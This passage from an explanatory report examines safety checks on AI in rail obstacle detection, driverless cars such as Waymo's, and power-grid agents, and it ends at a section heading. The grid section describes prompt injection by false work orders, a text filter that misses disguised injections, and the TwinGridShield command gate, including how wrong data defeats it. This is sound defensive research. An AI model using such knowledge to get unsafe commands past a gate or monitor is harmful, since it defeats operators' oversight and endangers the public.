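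- **Uncertainty:** they did not show that they had sufficiently reduced the model's different kinds of uncertainty.
- **Data drift:** methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed since training, but the project had not applied them to the train.

The gap in synthetic data is probably the most damaging. Schnitzer and colleagues count it among the concerns especially critical for this train, and much of the evidence that virtual testing could provide for the 1% target depends on resolving it. Zeller's slides from February 2025, a month before the project ended, still list the achieved failure rate as to be determined.

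The TÜV partners reviewed the assurance case as an exercise. Meller and colleagues report that the reviewers found the approach plausible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. TÜV NORD was more critical in its own summary, noting that the detector did not reach the required 600 metres and that the evidence was less mature than for conventional software. The approach seemed suitable in principle, but the project needed to apply it more thoroughly, especially in proving that its safety measures work as claimed. The project also had not examined whether the training tools were fit for safety work. This check matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a fault in a training tool can change what the model learns without leaving an error in any code that a reviewer would read.

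### Trials on the open network

AutomatedTrain, the German project whose obstacle detection can run in shadow mode, has a narrower task than safe.trAIn. Its trains run empty between the depot and the first or last station, at up to 40 km/h and under full ETCS supervision. Digitale Schiene Deutschland points out that the obstacle detector can therefore ignore collisions between trains, which ETCS already prevents. The low speed also shortens the distance at which the detector has to recognise a person.

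Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn have since demonstrated such a run at GoA 4, according to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*. On command, the train tested its own systems and set off without a driver. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* adds that the train searched for obstacles throughout the journey and could respond automatically. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but a few runs cannot establish a miss rate of 1%.

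A follow-up project, RemODtrAIn, is developing remote driving in depots over 5G. A person stays in control, with AI obstacle detection to support them. Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) lists tests with a high-speed ICE 4 in Cologne and a regional train in Annaberg-Buchholz.

### What the rail standards require

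Three European standards cover most of the approval work. EN 50126 describes the process from hazard analysis to operation, EN 50129 sets out the safety case (the railway term for an assurance case), and EN 50716 covers software development. An assessor independent of the developers then examines the evidence. The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Meller and colleagues equate safe.trAIn's 1% target with SIL 2.

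None of the three explains how to show that a learned system meets its SIL. Zeller and Schnitzer report that EN 50126 does not address machine learning and that EN 50716 discusses it only abstractly, in an annex. Meller and colleagues read EN 50716 more strictly, as recommending against using AI. Safe.trAIn's partners examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and found that most were not based on enough practical experience to recommend a method for a particular SIL. The partners kept the structure of EN 50129 and added sections on AI.

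*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) describes this lack of a route to certification as a major barrier to using neural networks in safety-critical railway equipment. TÜV NORD expects assessment to change. Assessors mostly check conventional software against rules, whereas a learned system requires more individual judgement about the specific use.

EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013 also allows a company to argue that a new system is at least as safe as an accepted reference system, and safe.trAIn chose the human driver as its reference. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) explains that this simplified approach requires the new system and the reference to have "similar" functions and interfaces, although the software takes over only some of what a driver does. Few measurements of how well drivers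 detect obstacles had been published, so Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre of Germany's Federal Railway Authority, published 711 of their own. They measured drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle at different speeds, with obstacles of different sizes and contrast.

Standards work is at an early stage. Safe.trAIn led to two German specifications, DIN DKE SPEC 99002 on terminology and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 on describing the conditions in which a railway AI system may operate. Neither sets a minimum performance level for a detector. A European research programme has accepted the project's overall architecture as a reference. The EU Agency for Railways maintains the technical specifications for ETCS, which since 2023 have included ATO up to GoA 2, where a driver still watches the track.

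### Can a learned detector carry a safety function?

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that railways do not currently use AI for obstacle detection because AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far below what SIL standards require. But accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, while the standards limit dangerous failures per hour, so comparing them requires multiplying the chance of missing an obstacle by how often a dangerous one appears.

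If a train runs 5,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time, a detection system with a 1% miss rate would fail to detect one obstacle every hundred years on average, or two per million hours. Across a fleet of 500 such trains, that would be five a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the public will tolerate errors from a machine at the rate it accepts from drivers, especially if the machine misses people any driver would have seen.

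*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) argues for using several detection channels whose failures are statistically independent, so that the whole system misses far fewer obstacles than any single channel. A railway could then use detectors that would be too unreliable alone.

Common-cause failures are hard to rule out. If every channel fails in one encounter in 50, perhaps because someone in dark clothing is lying on the track in heavy rain, the combined miss rate is at least 2%. Testing each channel separately would not reveal this. Engineers would have to test the channels together on several hundred realistic encounters, so redundancy would do little to reduce the amount of testing, which was its purpose. Combining lidar with cameras, and AI with conventional programs, makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't establish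 how often they still occur.

A more cautious design lets the learned detector add braking commands but never cancel one from conventional equipment. If the detector misses a person, the train is no less safe than it would be without the AI, and the main harm from an error is an unnecessary stop. This suits a train that still has a driver, on board or at a remote desk. It is not enough for a driverless train on an open line, because the conventional equipment would have to find people on its own. A lidar program without AI can detect an object in the way, but it may also stop the train for tall grass or a plastic bag. Meller and colleagues conclude that conventional automation is not good enough for this task, as does Zeller. If they are right, a railway that removes the driver at normal speeds has to rely on the learned detector for at least part of the safety function, or keep people off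 the track by other means, such as fences.

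## Road vehicles: checking an AI driver on board, in simulation and from a control centre

Roads have no equivalent of train protection. No signalling system shows how far ahead a car's lane is clear, and pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can enter it at any moment. A company that removes the driver therefore has to supply its own safeguards. Some run in the car, some run in the software used to train and test the AI driver, and some depend on control-centre staff who respond to requests for help when the AI driver can't confidently choose what to do.

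Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, uses all of these. It leads the American market for driverless taxis and has more than 1,000 of them in Los Angeles alone.

### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned systems. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates artificial traffic for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic judges how well the Driver drove. All three come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The largest versions are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate the large "teacher" models.

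One component of the Driver combines camera, lidar and radar data so that the car can react quickly. Another, a vision-language model that Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and propose a trajectory for the car.

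The Critic searches the logs of completed driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the Driver on it, and the Critic checks in the Simulator that the new Driver no longer has the fault. Waymo also runs a faster loop of reinforcement learning entirely in simulation. It releases a new version only once it has found no unreasonable risk through its safety process. A steering committee and a safety board, both internal, make that decision by comparing the remaining risk with targets set in advance (Waymo, 2025).

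The Critic therefore protects passengers only on later trips, and only from mistakes that it detects. Because it shares a foundation model with the Driver, both may also fail for the same reason. If the model cannot distinguish a closed motorway ramp from an open one, the Driver may enter the ramp and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. The Simulator might also leave out the detail that marks the ramp as closed. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, because improving it benefits all three systems. Complaints from passengers, police and regulators are a more independent check because they come from outside the model.

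During a trip, Waymo uses what it calls a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" as a gate to verify the trajectories that the Driver's model generates. Waymo does not explain what the layer checks, whether it is itself AI, how often it rejects a trajectory or what the car does next. The layer also seems not to be fully separate from the model, because the decoder that proposes trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and Waymo says the model's list of objects and road features makes validation possible. If the gate relied only on this list, it could not reject a path through a pedestrian whom the model had missed.

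### Crash rates and regulators' findings

Waymo claims that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. A peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human drivers in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the underlying crash reports are public. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). These figures cover the whole service, so they cannot show how many crashes the validation layer or the Critic prevented.

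The record is worse in particular situations that regulators have examined. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after some passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. It also stopped freeway rides that spring, then recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

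On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The DMV pointed out that this happened after Waymo had made corrections for similar incidents in May.

Waymo had known about this kind of error for about six months, and its release process had presumably approved a correction that did not work well enough. Its crash rate could still be low, because cars seldom meet a freeway closure and the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But the failure is fairly strong evidence that a learned critic and a simulator cannot yet be the only checks on how a car handles rare situations, even ones the company already knows about.

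### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a distance rule without AI

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is a set of rules that a conventional program can enforce on any driving software, including a learned driver. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility, and they require the car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

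The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here *v_r* is the speed of the car behind, *v_f* the speed of the car in front, and ρ the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at *a* throughout its response time and then brakes only at *b_min*, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at *b_max*.

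Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a* is 2 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second before it begins to brake. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it takes another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

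When the gap falls below this minimum, the car has to start braking within its response time, at *b_min* or harder. The minimum marks the edge of a safe set, as in aircraft run-time assurance. Mobileye's researchers proved that no collisions would happen if every car followed the rules. If only one car follows them, other cars may still hit it, but it will not be at fault.

The proof depends on the numbers that engineers choose. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum gap falls from 40 metres to 13. If it brakes at 4 but takes a full second to respond, the minimum rises to about 57. A cautious choice lengthens the journey, and other drivers will cut into a 57-metre gap, so the car then has to brake to restore it. Setting *b_max* too low is more dangerous, because the car in front may stop in less space than the formula allows.

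Like the aircraft monitors, RSS depends on correct measurements. It also would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction zones, because a closed lane can be empty. To stay out, the car has to interpret the cones and signs correctly.

### Language models that flag unusual scenes

Researchers have tried to supply this understanding with language models, which have broad general knowledge. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi and colleagues, 2023) describes using one as a monitor. A vision system listed what the car could see, and the language model judged whether anything on the list might mislead the driving software. Examples included a truck carrying traffic lights and a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The vision system identifies such objects correctly, so an ordinary check for sensor faults would miss the problem. The language model's judgements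 broadly matched people's, but a model that writes out its reasoning is slow for a moving car.

Sinha and colleagues (2024) addressed the delay in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. Their monitor works in two stages:

1. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the monitor compares it with stored embeddings of normal scenes. If none is similar enough, the scene counts as unusual.
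2. A larger language model then considers whether the unusual scene is dangerous and which fallback to use. Until it answers, the planner chooses only movements that keep those fallbacks within reach.

The fast comparison detected unusual scenes better than asking a much larger GPT model to reason about each one. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a system that does the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, it works out what could fail and where the robot could safely go, so that in an emergency it only has to plan a path there. It classified dangerous situations more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted on the spot, and the researchers tested it in simulation and on a small drone. The results are encouraging, but a drone with a few prepared landing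 places is a much easier case than a taxi in traffic.

Waymo applies the idea in a commercial service using a vision-language model, but the model is part of the Waymo Driver, not a separate monitor. Waymo's description of the model does not include its detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributes.

These figures would have to be demanding. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in two seconds, which is the whole following distance in the RSS example. False alarms may be the harder problem. If a monitor checks the scene once a second and wrongly flags 1 normal scene in 1,000, each car raises between three and four false alarms an hour. If every alarm made the car ask a person for help, a fleet of 1,000 cars would send 60 unnecessary requests a minute.

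### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars requested help at once. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but in some cases a car sends staff a request to confirm that it may proceed and stands still at the junction until they answer. The staff act as a safeguard by advising the car, but they do not take control of it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

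Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services, that its cars began to encounter dark traffic signals at about noon and at first had no notable trouble. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

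Waymo cautions that not all these stops happened at dark signals, since some cars were stuck in traffic. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) also reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) record 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes.

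Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. The transport agency warns that its count is probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

### How one grid fault overloaded the whole fleet's fallback

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, but hundreds of cars depended on one team of staff, and the same blackout triggered their requests for help.

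To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 800 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for help an hour, so the staff receive about 13 requests a minute and answer almost immediately.

In a blackout, each car might send the staff a request after every ten minutes of driving, which would produce 80 requests a minute across the fleet. A queue forms, but waiting cars send no new requests, so it stops growing once half the fleet, 400 cars, is standing still. Each of them then waits about ten minutes for a reply, compared with nearly no wait before requests per car rose sixfold. If each car sent requests half as often, the staff could just about keep up.

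A company that sized its team by assuming that cars need help independently of one another would have had plenty of spare capacity on every day except the day of the blackout. This was a fleet-wide common-cause failure, in which a grid fault made the cars uncertain and the resulting flood of requests disabled the safeguard for uncertain cars. The blackout also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun to call cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. Testing a single car at a single dark junction would not have revealed any of these problems.

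The confirmation requests also resemble a gate's false refusals. Waymo introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was small, and most of the stopped cars eventually drove on without anyone fetching them. An unnecessary pause by one car is harmless, but hundreds of cars pausing in the same district during a blackout block ambulances at a time when more are needed.

### Changes after the power cut

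Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars, so that they ask for confirmation less often. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars no longer need to contact remote staff when they encounter dark traffic signals in a regional outage.

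This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check during a blackout, so safety at dark junctions depends more on the Driver's judgement. The change may well be worthwhile, given how many dark signals the cars crossed that day, but Waymo has not published how often staff's answers prevented a mistake.

Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. The city disagreed, and its transport agency asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, exercises with public agencies to test those plans, and data on where and how long cars stop. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. At a city hearing in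 March 2026, Waymo apologised, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded that both sides thought the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

California's DMV has since adopted stricter rules under a state law, AB 1777. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. During the blackout, one dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first asked companies to keep away from a fire.

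A car stuck in traffic cannot obey such an order, however quickly the company answers. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning and a digital boundary meant to manage traffic. Some ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some. Waymo's fix for blackouts did not apply because the crowd, not the traffic lights, caused the trouble. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove through testing that their cars can handle large events.

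### Road-vehicle standards and the UN regulation

Four documents cover most of the safety engineering for automated cars, and the blackout helps to show how they differ.

**ISO 26262** covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a short circuit in a brake controller. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The cars that waited at dark junctions had no such malfunction, so this standard would have done little to prevent the stoppages.

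**ISO 21448**, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A typical example is a car failing to recognise a construction zone. Developers look for conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and try to reduce the remaining risk. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term the standard also uses, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026).

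**ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers how training data is chosen, how a model is trained and tested, and how it is monitored after release. It would apply to a learned safeguard, such as a language-model monitor, as it does to the learned driver, but not to an RSS program. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

**UL 4600**, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires the company to make an assurance case for the complete autonomous product and an independent assessor to examine it. The case has to cover the people and infrastructure the vehicle depends on, so it is the natural place to consider what happens when every car calls the control centre at once. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design.

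The new UN rules on automated driving also rely on this kind of argument. On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including virtual ones), evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring after release. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A report of an earlier session, published on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, says the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A company could probably meet the rules with a learned critic, an RSS program or both, as long as its evidence is good enough.

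The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer whose car is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UNECE official said in an AFP news agency report carried by CTV News that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, which gives its members six months to object to a new regulation.

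## Power grids: testing an AI agent's commands on a network model

Power flows are easier to predict than the pedestrians around a driverless car because electricity follows known physical laws. A grid operator that knows the state of its network can calculate where power would flow after a command without having any equipment carry it out. A gate can therefore test each command on a network twin, a computer model of the grid that the operator keeps up to date, and block those that would overload a line or cut off customers.

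TwinGridShield is a research prototype of such a gate and does not use AI itself. The agents it guards are built on language models. They plan a series of steps and call other software to carry them out.

### From running studies to proposing actions

The first grid agents ran calculations for engineers. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer types a request, such as to raise demand at one point of a test grid. The language model chooses which program to run, a conventional solver does the calculation, and the model explains the result. GridMind can change only a stored test case and is not connected to equipment.

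An agent that takes every number from a solver avoids inventing figures, but its analysis can still be wrong. Jin and colleagues asked six language models which lines would cause the most trouble if they failed in a standard grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Five models reported a worst overload of 137%, while the sixth listed slightly different lines and reported 165%. In one session printed in the paper, the solver reported success although generation was about 374 MW short of demand. The agent pointed out the mismatch and recommended checks, but also rated the solution's quality as good.

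PowerAgent, an open-source project at Harvard, connects language models to simulation programs that engineers already use, according to the project's *Open-Source Agentic AI for the Power Grids*. In *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*, Xie (2025) presented PowerAgent to a committee of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. He described it as a co-pilot that keeps engineers in control, and warned that agents tend to make mistakes when they perform complex tasks from start to finish.

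Utilities have begun to use agents for planning. Duke Energy's agents prepare and run studies of new grid connections. Amazon Web Services, which supplies the agents, claims they cut data preparation from two weeks to hours. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that Duke's engineers make all the final decisions.

How well agents do depends heavily on the task. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, built an agent from the features that published systems share and gave it planning problems at six levels of difficulty. It solved only the two easiest levels, and only on grids of up to 1,000 buses. At the third level, it had to test whether the grid near a new customer could withstand the loss of any single line, generator or load. One language model used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (word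 fragments), mostly to work out what counted as such a loss, and never sent a case to the solver. *PowerDAG* (2026) reports 98% success for GPT-5.5 on studies of local grids, but that agent could look up worked examples of similar studies.

Some agents now propose actions for power grids. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to suggest which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to reduce wildfire risk. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), Zhang, Saber and colleagues in Canada present a system that proposes switching, battery use and cuts in demand to deal with overloads and abnormal voltages. The system has worked only on simulated grids, and they call it an exploration, not a finished product.

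### How a valid command can overload a line

Agents usually have to write commands in a fixed format so that another program can reject any that name a nonexistent line. But a correctly formatted command can still do damage, as a three-bus grid shows.

Suppose identical lines connect the three buses in a triangle, and a power station at bus 1 sends 90 MW to a town at bus 3. The power takes both routes. Engineers often estimate the split with a simplified calculation called DC power flow, which they use for ordinary alternating-current grids despite its name:

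flow from bus i to bus j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

Here θ is the voltage angle at a bus, which measures how far its alternating voltage is ahead of or behind the others. The line's reactance, *x*, opposes the flow. The route through bus 2 has two lines, so it has twice the reactance of the direct line and carries half as much power, 30 MW compared with 60 MW.

Now the agent commands "open line 1–3", which disconnects the direct line. All 90 MW moves to the route through bus 2. Nothing is overloaded if each line there can carry 100 MW, but if each can carry only 80 MW, both are overloaded by 12.5%. They may then sag as they heat up, or protective equipment may disconnect them and black out the town. If line 2–3 was already out for maintenance, the command cuts the town off at once.

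The command is worded the same way in all three cases, so the gate cannot distinguish them by checking the command's format or whether the agent has permission to switch the line. It needs data on the state of the grid.

### How TwinGridShield handles a command

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, starts from the kind of attack described in the introduction, such as a false work order that tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line. This is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in its source material as an instruction. TwinGridShield handles each command as follows:

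1. The agent sends its proposal to the gate. It has no credentials for the equipment, so it cannot send commands there directly.
2. The gate compares the proposal with a closed list of four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a share of the demand at a bus, or do nothing. It also checks that the equipment exists and that the numbers are within the allowed range.
3. It applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and calculates the new flows with DC power flow.
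4. It checks that the network is still in one piece, that no line or generator exceeds its limit, and that the command does not disconnect too much demand, either in total or at critical sites.
5. If the command passes every check, the gate releases it to the control system. Otherwise nothing happens on the grid, and the gate sends a list of the broken limits to control-room staff or a separately certified controller.

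In symbols, the gate releases command *a* in grid state *x* only if:

a is on the command list, and f̂(x, a) ∈ S

Here f̂(x, a) is the state the twin predicts after the command, and *S* is the set of states that satisfy all the limits.

Unlike Simplex, the aircraft design, TwinGridShield has no backup controller of its own to take over. Refusing a command leaves the grid unchanged, which is fine only if the grid was already safe. Suppose two lines are overloaded and the agent proposes a command that would relieve one of them. The predicted state still contains an overload, so TwinGridShield refuses the command under its release rule, even though the command would help. Staff then have to act, and they may have little time because the lines are overloaded.

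TwinGridShield also keeps a log that reveals later tampering. Each entry *r* records a fingerprint of the grid state, the command, the decision and the reason for it. The program then calculates a short code, called a hash, from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

If someone changes an old refusal to an approval, the hashes of that entry and every later entry change. When Rafy altered an old decision in a test, the check detected it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the operator also needs to keep trusted copies of some hashes elsewhere.

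Such a log would partly fill the gap in utilities' records that Wilden reported. It would show which commands the agent proposed and why the gate allowed or blocked them, but not which documents led the agent to propose them.

### The release guarantee and its three assumptions

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the limits in *S*, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
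2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the limits cover.

The proof is short. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is within the limits, and by the third assumption the real state is the same as the predicted one, so it is within the limits too. Almost all the difficulty is in making the assumptions true.

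The first two depend on access control, which engineers can inspect and test. A forgotten maintenance connection would break them, as would a control system that still accepts the agent's old password. Agents may well use the gate voluntarily. In a simulation in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) where agents could choose whether to use a gate, one built on Anthropic's Haiku model used it in 93% of trials, and one built on Sonnet used it in all of them. Requiring its use did not clearly reduce violations. These results are reassuring about the two models' willingness to use a gate, but the operator still cannot leave the choice to the agent, because the proof holds only if every command passes through the gate.

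The third assumption can never hold exactly, because every network model simplifies and every measurement has some error. In the three-bus grid, the gate would approve opening the direct line if its records rated the lines through bus 2 at 100 MW. If their true rating were 80 MW, opening the direct line would overload them, even though the gate had worked as designed. Corrupted data that mislead both the agent and the gate could have the same effect.

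### What the 14-bus test measured

Rafy tested the gate on a standard simulated grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The grid has no usable line ratings, so he assigned each line a rating of 35% above its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. He ran 1,000 trials with different levels of demand and treated the agent as under attack in 500 of them.

A random generator, not a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% under attack and 6% otherwise, so the test provides no evidence of how often an attacker could mislead a real agent.

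In the 500 attacked trials, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands. A format check stopped none of them because all were correctly formatted. A text filter that looked for typical signs of prompt injection released 210, missing the attacks in disguised wording and those hidden in a retrieved procedure. TwinGridShield released none of the unsafe commands and refused no safe ones in all 1,000 trials.

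The text filter also failed in the trials without an attack. Rafy's totals imply that the generator proposed 40 unsafe commands in those trials, and the filter released all 40 because there was no suspicious text to find. The gate refused all 40. For an operator whose agent makes mistakes without being attacked, this failure of the filter may matter more than the attacks.

The zero miss rate is much weaker evidence than it appears, because Rafy used the same DC model, grid data and limits to label commands as unsafe and to run the gate. If the model was wrong about a power line, the label and the gate's decision were wrong in the same way, so the test could not detect the error. As Rafy acknowledges, the result shows that the program applies its own rule correctly. This is useful as a software test, but it does not measure how often the gate would miss unsafe commands on a real grid.

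To estimate the effect of errors in the model, Rafy ran another 1,000 proposals in which the gate's data differed from the simulated truth. In one version, the real demand at each bus was randomly above or below the gate's figure. In the other, every line's true rating was lower than the gate assumed. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted:

| Size of error | Demand wrong by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
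|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand did less harm because overestimates at some buses partly cancelled out underestimates at others. The rating errors were all dangerous because they overstated how much power the lines could safely carry. This can happen on a real grid, since hot, still weather lowers the safe limit for overhead lines, often across a whole region at once.

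The agent in the introduction's example issues 500 commands a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. A miss rate of 30% would let through about one unsafe command a week. A real operator's figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how many commands come close to a limit and how accurate the ratings are.

A safety margin would help. If the gate in the three-bus example counted only 80% of each recorded rating, it would refuse to put 90 MW on the route through bus 2. But it would also refuse when the lines could carry 100 MW, so the operator would lose some capacity. Rafy's test does not measure this loss. It found no false refusals when the true ratings were lower than the recorded ones, but none were possible, because a command that is safe with lower ratings is also safe with higher ones.

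The gate took less than half a millisecond per command for 95% of commands on the 14-bus grid. Checks on a real transmission network, which has thousands of buses, would take longer, but there is usually time for them before a planned switching operation.

### Grid-Agent's validation agent

Grid-Agent uses a second agent to check the first agent's plan. The planner, a language model, writes a list of actions. An executor applies them to a copy of the network, and a validator runs another power-flow analysis. If the plan has removed the violations without causing new ones, the validator approves it. If the plan has not improved the grid, the validator restores the copy to its earlier state and returns the task to the planner for another attempt.

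It is unclear how much AI the validator uses. Zhang and colleagues describe it as one of several specialised agents, and Rafy lists it as a language-model sandbox, an isolated place to try out actions. But the algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper requires only a power-flow solver and a list of violations. If ordinary code makes the decision, the validator resembles TwinGridShield's gate. If a language model does, a document that misleads the planner could also mislead the validator.

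In some ways Grid-Agent checks more than TwinGridShield. It uses the full alternating-current equations, so it can detect voltages that are too high or too low, and it tests whole plans instead of single commands. It can also build on a partial improvement, whereas TwinGridShield's rule would refuse any command that left a line overloaded.

However, the validator is mainly meant to help the planner find a solution. As published, the algorithm stops after a set number of attempts and returns the network state it has reached, even if violations remain. An operator would still need a check that can block that result before it is applied to real equipment.

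The published results measure the planning more than the checking. Grid-Agent resolved every scenario, on grids of up to 69 buses, with four of the six language models tested as planner, and it resolved 63% and 44% with the two smallest models. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the validator approved a plan it should have rejected. The planner and validator also rely on the same network model, so a wrong line rating would introduce the same error into both.

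An operator could combine the two designs by having an agent like Grid-Agent search for a plan and a separate conventional gate check each command before release. The gate would need its own source of line ratings, or it would repeat the agent's mistakes.

### What a check on single commands misses

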